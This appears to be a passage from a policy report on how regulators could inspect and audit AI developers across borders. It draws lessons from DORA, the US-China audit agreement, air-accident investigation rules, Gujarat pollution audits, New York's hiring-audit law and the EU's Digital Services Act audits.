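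The EBA's *The European Supervisory Authorities and UK financial regulators sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) announced an agreement with UK financial regulators in January. Pinsent Masons' *DORA and UK inspection powers differ, EU-UK agreement highlights* notes that the agreement gives the two sides different inspection rights. EU inspectors in Britain need the supplier's consent and no objection from the UK regulators. UK inspectors in the EU must notify the EU authorities, but the agreement does not require them to get permission from those authorities or consent from the supplier. They would still have to deal with national regulators such as Germany's BaFin. The UK had not yet designated any supplier under its own scheme, so the difference had no practical effect yet.

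DORA may start to apply directly to AI developers. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. A company can apply for designation for a fee of €50,000 and should receive an answer within six months. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the current list, and the officials gave no timetable.

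Designation would give European inspectors a way into an AI developer's offices that the AI Act does not provide. But they would be checking whether banks could rely on the developer's services, not investigating why a model misjudged patients. An inspection might examine how the developer tests and announces updates, and so help hospitals indirectly. The first designations are only a year old, so there is little evidence yet of how companies respond when inspectors ask to visit them abroad.

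### How American inspectors reached Chinese audit files

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but Chinese authorities obstructed it in mainland China and Hong Kong for over a decade, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Chinese officials worried about state secrets in the auditors' working papers and regarded foreign inspections as a challenge to China's sovereignty.

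In 2020, Congress passed a law barring a company's shares from trading in the United States if the PCAOB could not fully inspect the company's auditor for three consecutive years, as Jones Day's *U.S. and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022) explains. Roughly 200 Chinese companies risked losing their American listings, and Congress was considering shortening the deadline to two years, which it later did.

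The PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) describes three provisions that would give the PCAOB complete access if China honoured them. The PCAOB alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors could see complete working papers and keep the information they needed. They could also interview and take testimony from anyone involved in the audits.

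The PCAOB tested the agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December 2022 it concluded that it had received complete access. According to a statement reproduced by the legal publisher CCH, this was the first time China had allowed inspections that met American standards, and access would have to continue in later years.

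In May 2023 the PCAOB reported that its inspections had found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it reviewed, and later that year it fined three Chinese firms a total of $7.9 million. The Chinese government had resisted inspections for more than ten years, but it allowed them within two years of a credible threat to its companies' access to US capital markets.

The success was incomplete. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. These companies probably had the most sensitive files, and they avoided inspection by delisting. An AI developer with something dangerous to hide and few European customers could likewise avoid inspection by leaving the European market.

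### The air-accident rules

Aviation has the most developed system for investigating a failure that involves several countries. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, requires the country where an accident happens to investigate it. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where the airline is based, may each appoint an accredited representative, who can bring technical advisers from the manufacturer or the airline.

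The representatives may visit the scene, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, receive copies of relevant documents and take part in discussions of the causes. Other countries must provide relevant information when the investigators request it. The investigating country should publish a preliminary account within 30 days and, if possible, a final report within a year. Before publishing the final report, it must send a draft to the other countries involved, which normally have 60 days to comment. The purpose is to prevent accidents, and the rules exclude apportioning blame.

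When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, Ethiopia led the investigation. It sent the flight recorders to France, which had the equipment to read them, and American investigators took part because Boeing had designed and built the aircraft. The final report took almost four years. The US National Transportation Safety Board then published its own comments, objecting that the report had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Although the investigators disagreed, the system gave the manufacturer's country access to the evidence and gave readers a second opinion.

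Annex 13 works less well when the country in charge of the investigation has something to hide. Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020 and did not have the flight recorders read until July, in France. Other governments could protest, but Annex 13 gave them no way to seize the recorders.

### Which arrangement would suit AI

The three arrangements rely on different reasons to cooperate:

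| | DORA | US-China audit agreement | Annex 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Continuing supervision | Continuing inspection | Finding the cause of an accident |
| Why a company or government admits outsiders | Contracts and European customers | Threat of exclusion from US stock markets | Treaty duties and mutual benefit |
| Access abroad | Premises and records, with consent | Complete audit papers and staff | Evidence and documents, through official representatives |
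| Main weakness | Supplier or its government can refuse | Companies can leave the market | No penalty for a government that obstructs |
| Most useful part for AI | Audit rights in contracts | A test of access before relying on it | Roles fixed before the failure |

The contract rights in DORA would be the easiest to copy. Hospitals in one country could adopt a standard contract that requires their software suppliers to obtain audit rights from developers and cloud hosts. No foreign government would have to agree, because a US developer is free to sell access to its records as part of its service. The developer might refuse a small customer, but would find it harder to refuse every hospital in Germany. The contract would need to cover investigations as well as routine audits, and name the records that the developer must provide.

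The audit agreement is a less promising model for Europe. The United States could threaten China because Chinese companies wanted American investors more than those investors needed them. Europe depends heavily on American AI models, and the US government has already threatened tariffs over European fines. The Commission might persuade a single developer, but a general threat to exclude uncooperative American developers would be expensive to carry out and therefore hard to believe.

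Annex 13 fits the hospital's case well. Germany, where the patients were harmed, would lead the investigation. The United States, as the developer's home country, and Ireland, where the servers are, would each appoint a representative. Each representative could collect evidence under their own country's law and bring an expert from the company. The United States would also benefit because its representative would see the hospital's records and could object if Germany blamed the model for a fault in the software firm's prompt.

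The comparison with air accidents is weaker for a model used in many countries, because an aircraft crashes in one place but one update might cause errors in 40 countries on the same day. Those countries could let the one with the clearest cases lead the investigation, much as Annex 13 allows one country to delegate an investigation to another. A larger difficulty is that few countries have investigators who could represent them in an AI inquiry, whereas almost every country has an authority that investigates air accidents. A treaty among the few countries with such investigators would be more realistic than a worldwide one, and they could write down its procedures before negotiating binding duties.

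### Joint tests and warnings between governments

Some governments already test AI models together. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. A wider network of national institutes has since run joint exercises on how models behave in different languages and how to test AI agents. These exercises help countries agree on methods, which would make investigators in one country more likely to accept results from another.

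Developers took part voluntarily in the American and British tests, and in one exercise the network used models whose weights anyone could download, which avoided questions of confidential access. The tests therefore do not amount to cross-border inspection. An institute that has tested a model with a foreign partner will know whom to call after a failure, but it still needs a legal basis to send that partner a company's logs.

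Cooperation between the United States and China is at an earlier stage. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. If AI agents from one country were attacking hospitals in the other, for example, a warning through such a channel could allow the government that received it to stop the attack and order the company involved to keep its records before they expired.

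The warning would not entitle the other government to see those records. A Chinese company would still need official approval before answering an American investigator, and the US government would be very reluctant to let Chinese officials examine an advanced model. The two countries could start with a short list of facts to exchange within a day, such as the time of the incident, the systems affected and whether the agents were still active.

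### Bringing the test to the model

Investigators could avoid some of these obstacles by leaving the evidence where it is. Casper and colleagues' idea of running any analysis on a model without copying its weights would also work across a border. A German investigator could work at the developer's office, connect securely from Germany, or send her tests to an American institute to run. The weights would stay on the developer's computers, and the developer could check that the results contained no trade secrets.

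Remote access helps less with the patients' records, because under the GDPR, letting someone in the United States view data on an Irish server normally counts as sending it to the United States. The investigator should therefore keep the real conversations in the EU and test the developer's copy of the model with invented patients, or with records that nobody can trace to a person.

In the hospital's case there may be a better option. If the cloud host ran the model in Ireland, it already had the weights there. The software firm could supply the requests that went wrong, and the host could run both versions of the model on them in a sealed part of its Irish data centre, so neither the weights nor the patients' words would have to cross the Atlantic. The test would also include the host's own software.

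The investigator would need to know that she was testing the right model. If the developer ran the test, it could substitute a better-behaved version, and she might not notice. The host could reduce this risk by recording a digital fingerprint of each version's weights when it first installed them and checking the fingerprint again before the test. A dishonest host could falsify the record and the check, but it would have less reason to do so than the developer, unless its own software was under suspicion.

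For this arrangement to work, the host would have to keep the old version and agree with the developer in advance that it could run that version for an investigator. The German authority would also need the host's agreement or an Irish authority's help. Even then, the test could establish only that the update had made the assistant more likely to miss sepsis, and the people who could explain why the developer had released the update would still be in the United States.

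## Whether audits lead to correction

An investigator could prove that the update made the triage assistant miss sepsis, and the developer could still release its next update without telling anyone. Supporters of auditors, regulators and investigation boards all expect findings to change what companies do. There is little evidence on whether findings change what AI developers do, because compulsory audits in Illinois do not begin until 2028 and the European Commission has so far only requested information. More evidence is available from pollution control, hiring software and online platforms.

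### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chooses and pays. The safeguards were strict on paper. An auditor could lose its certification for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

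Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to two years of reformed audits.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about $480 on average | A central pool, about $900 on average |
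| Re-checks by a second team | None that could affect the auditor | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The ordinary audits were nearly worthless. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the second team found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about $800, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

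The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because an honest report was likely to bring a heavy penalty mainly when a plant was far over the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the plant was less than 50% over.

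### How far the trial applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries. They also could not separate the effects of the four changes, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The trial lasted only two years, and re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator had approved the changes and joined the study team. Its interest may have made auditors behave better.

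The conflict of interest is the part that applies most directly to AI, since Illinois developers will also choose and pay their auditors. Re-checks are harder to apply to AI. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the numbers, and it could repeat an AI auditor's tests if the developer had kept the same version of the model. But two honest auditors might disagree about whether a company's senior safety staff have real authority, and no measurement could settle the disagreement.

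Re-checks also put less pressure on auditors who do few audits. A team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each audit had a 20% chance of a re-check, a team doing 15 would face at least one in 96% of years, while an AI auditor with two clients would face one in only 36%. To get the same effect with AI auditors, a regulator would have to repeat part of every audit, which is feasible because there are so few large developers.

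AI regulators also lack the Gujarat board's record of punishing plants. In the year before the trial began, the board had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the participating plants. A truthful audit of an AI developer will have less effect if the developer doubts that anyone will act on the findings.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023 and relies mainly on publicity. Employers must post the results of a yearly bias audit on their websites. The law sets no maximum for bias and does not require employers to correct bias that an audit finds. Lawmakers expected that applicants would avoid employers with poor results and that employers would choose fairer tools.

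Few employers posted audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted one.

The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies, so the other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has interpreted the law narrowly or is ignoring it. The law did change what one employer did, but only where the law applied. That employer said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York.

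The published results look suspiciously good. Auditors divide the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the most favoured group, and US employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. People who worked in the audit industry said in interviews for a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

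That choice can make financial sense. The fine for one violation lasting a whole year is at most $547,500, while a published audit showing bias could help applicants or a federal agency bring a much more expensive case. A duty to publish can therefore discourage disclosure of the problems that most need correction.

The city did little to change this calculation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the state comptroller, who examined enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. The agency depended on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

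After the review, the agency agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the hiring tools. These are only promises so far, but the audit of the regulator produced them within months, and there is little sign that two years of employer audits had achieved as much.

### What auditors found at the large platforms

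The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives auditors a broader task. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year at their own expense (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Outsiders had often doubted whether the data platforms published about themselves were reliable or complete (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*), and the audits offered a way to check.

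Nineteen services published their first audit reports in late 2024. According to KPMG, one of the auditors, 18 of them received a negative overall opinion, either adverse or qualified. A service can receive a negative opinion for failing only a few of the dozens of obligations the audits cover.

Auditors were much gentler on the most important duties, which require platforms to assess and reduce risks, such as those to public health and elections. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews all 19 reports and finds that most conclusions on these duties were favourable. Auditors mainly checked whether a platform had a documented process. At least three recommended clearer rules on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not judge whether a feature already launched should have had one.

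Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, traces part of the problem to the standards that auditors used. EY, which audited Facebook, agreed with Meta, Facebook's owner, not to give opinions on what the law means. EY copied the text of each duty into its report and, where Meta had defined a term, used Meta's definition. The DSA requires platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's version did not stay switched on, but EY's report did not mention this as a problem.

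The reports did make some of these company definitions public. For example, Facebook takes a duty to handle certain complaints without undue delay to mean within 72 hours. A regulator or a court can now challenge that figure.

Auditors also declined to reach conclusions where conclusions might have been most useful. EY gave none on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok, because the European Commission was investigating the companies on those points and might hold evidence the auditors had not seen. Four services received no conclusion on their main risk duties for this reason. An industry group that includes the large audit firms had recommended the practice. Holznagel finds no basis for it in the DSA, and points out that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also gave no assurance on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms.

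The auditors' caution is understandable, because they could be sued if a regulator later reached the opposite conclusion. But an AI auditor who followed the same practice would give no opinion on OpenAI's safeguards while the Commission was examining the attack on Hugging Face.

### Whether the platforms changed anything

The social network X is the clearest test because its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor to issue negative conclusions on the main risk duties. Among other faults, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system and advertising affected the risks covered by those duties. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but did not provide it.

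A platform that receives audit recommendations must report within a month on how it will carry them out, or explain why it won't. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on risk, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently. This was a reasonable argument about the disputed duties, since X might have had to redo the work, but it could have produced the missing assessment under any interpretation.

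X then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld conclusions on the points under investigation. The DSA allows a platform to change auditors, and Albert acknowledges that some other EU audit rules require it, to protect auditors' independence. But BDO's audit did not establish whether X had corrected the faults FTI found.

Of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors by the second round of reports, in November 2025. That round covered 23 services, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Platforms may have made smaller improvements that are hard to see from outside, such as better records. But the regulator prompted the best-known change under the DSA. TikTok withdrew a scheme that rewarded users for watching videos after the Commission opened proceedings against the company in 2024. The Commission also fined X €120 million in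 December 2025 for breaching transparency rules, based on its own findings.

Terzis and colleagues predicted in 2024 that traditional audit firms might weaken the DSA's audits. The first two rounds of audits support much of that prediction. Three accounting firms carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, and the one auditor that took a different approach lost its client.

### What refusal would cost a $20 billion company

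An AI developer deciding whether to admit an auditor or correct a fault will also consider the penalty. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide revenue. The Illinois General Assembly set fixed limits of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The table applies these limits, and New York's, to a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Time the company takes to earn it |
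|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, one violation lasting a year | $547,500 | 0.003% | 14 minutes |
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

Suppose an audit would require $2 million of staff time and have a one in ten chance of exposing a fault that led to $100 million in lawsuits and lost business. Granting access would cost the company $12 million on average. Under the Illinois Act, refusing would cost at most $1 million the first time, even if the attorney general persuaded a court that an audit without access did not count. If the state then fined the company once a year for the missing audit, ten years of refusal would cost $28 million, compared with $120 million for ten years of access on the same assumptions.

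Under the AI Act, whether refusal is cheaper than compliance depends on how likely the Commission is to fine the company. If the fine would be $60 million, a tenth of the maximum, refusal is cheaper only when the chance of being fined is below 20%. A modest fine that companies expect could therefore deter refusal more than a much larger one they think unlikely.

The calculation changes if the company already knows about a serious violation. The Act sets the same maximum fine for refusing access as for the violation, so refusing would not reduce the maximum. But a company that fears lawsuits could still value keeping the violation hidden at more than $600 million.

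The Commission's power to restrict sales may then matter more than the fine. If the company earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, eight weeks without those sales would cost it about $615 million, slightly more than the largest possible fine. The Act gives the Illinois attorney general no comparable power.

These sums do not include damage to reputation. A large developer that published no audit in Illinois would stand out, whereas an employer in New York can say that the law does not cover its tool. Anthropic and OpenAI also supported the Illinois Act and would be embarrassed to defy it. These pressures may well be enough to make the best-known companies comply, but they are weaker for a developer that sells mainly to other businesses and has little public reputation.

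### Ways to make findings count

If an auditor had found in January that the developer of the hospital's model changed models without telling its customers, publishing the finding might have been enough to protect the patients. The software firm could have switched to a fixed version name and tested each new version on sepsis. But the firm would have needed to see the report, and audits can be hard to find. The students in New York clicked through an average of 19 pages per employer to look for them. A public register would solve this problem cheaply and make it obvious when a report was missing.

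A developer could also remove the finding from the published version as a trade secret. Illinois requires the developer to keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so a court might eventually see what was removed, but the software firm needs to know in January. The auditor could state publicly whether the redactions are reasonable. Brundage and colleagues report that METR has done this for a company's safety document. A law could require such a statement in every audit.

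A company that must respond by a deadline has to take a position, although that position can be a refusal, as X showed. Unenforceable recommendations still sometimes work. Organisations adopt about four-fifths of those they receive from the US National Transportation Safety Board, perhaps because the board has a strong reputation and keeps a public record of their answers. An AI auditor whom the company can replace has neither advantage.

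Follow-up audits should make it harder for a company to leave a fault uncorrected, but only if someone has to revisit the earlier findings. A law could require each new auditor to list its predecessor's recommendations and report which ones the company has carried out. Under such a rule, X could still have replaced FTI with BDO, but BDO would have had to report whether the assessment was still missing.

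An order to fix a fault is the most direct remedy, and it suits faults with a clear repair. A regulator could order the developer to give customers 30 days' notice of changes, then check that it did. Ordering a company to improve its safety culture would be harder. An order to withdraw the model makes more sense as a last resort for a developer that ignores a narrower order, since other hospitals may depend on the model.

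The risk of a lawsuit can lead a company to correct a fault or to hide it. A developer that had read the January finding and done nothing would find it harder to call the missed sepsis cases unforeseeable, which gives it a reason to act. The Illinois Act does not let victims sue for a breach of the Act itself, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. The same risk gives companies a reason to hide findings, as in New York. Legislators could reduce this problem by giving some legal protection to a company only if it publishes a fault and repairs it promptly.

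Insurance could reward correction sooner, because an insurer can raise premiums or refuse cover before anyone is hurt. This works only if the company needs the insurance, and a developer with $20 billion in revenue might choose to bear its own losses unless it is required to buy cover. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and to require developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover for those risks.

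### Who should pay the auditor

Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors who compete for developers' business will approve systems without proper scrutiny. They list other ways to fund audits, including insurers, a regulator-run fund, an industry levy and payments from business customers in sensitive fields. They do not recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. The Gujarat trial is one of the few tests of such alternatives.

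Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, since they pay when a risk turns out worse than they thought. But an insurer whose policy is capped at $500 million loses the same amount in a $500 million disaster as in a $50 billion one, so it would have too little reason to look for the catastrophic risks that the Illinois Act addresses. Hospitals would care about ordinary faults such as missed sepsis, but each would prefer that another hospital pay for the audit.

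A levy avoids both problems. At 0.05% of revenue, it would cost the $20 billion company $10 million a year, and five companies of that size would pay $50 million in total. Illinois already has a way to collect it, because the Act makes large developers share the state's cost of administering the law. The legislature could add auditors' fees to that charge.

Changing who pays would achieve little if developers still chose their auditors, because a firm with a reputation for leniency would still win more work. In Gujarat the researchers changed both who paid the auditors and who chose them. Random assignment would be more awkward for AI, since a new auditor needs months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business. A regulator might therefore assign each AI auditor for three years and have a second firm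 repeat some of the work every year. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body with the power to withdraw auditors' accreditation, and this body could also assign the auditors.

A shortage of auditors would limit all of this at first. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer and one of them already advised that developer, the regulator would have only two to draw lots between. The regulator could still pay the auditors from the levy and check their work, and a developer that disliked a finding still could not replace its auditor.
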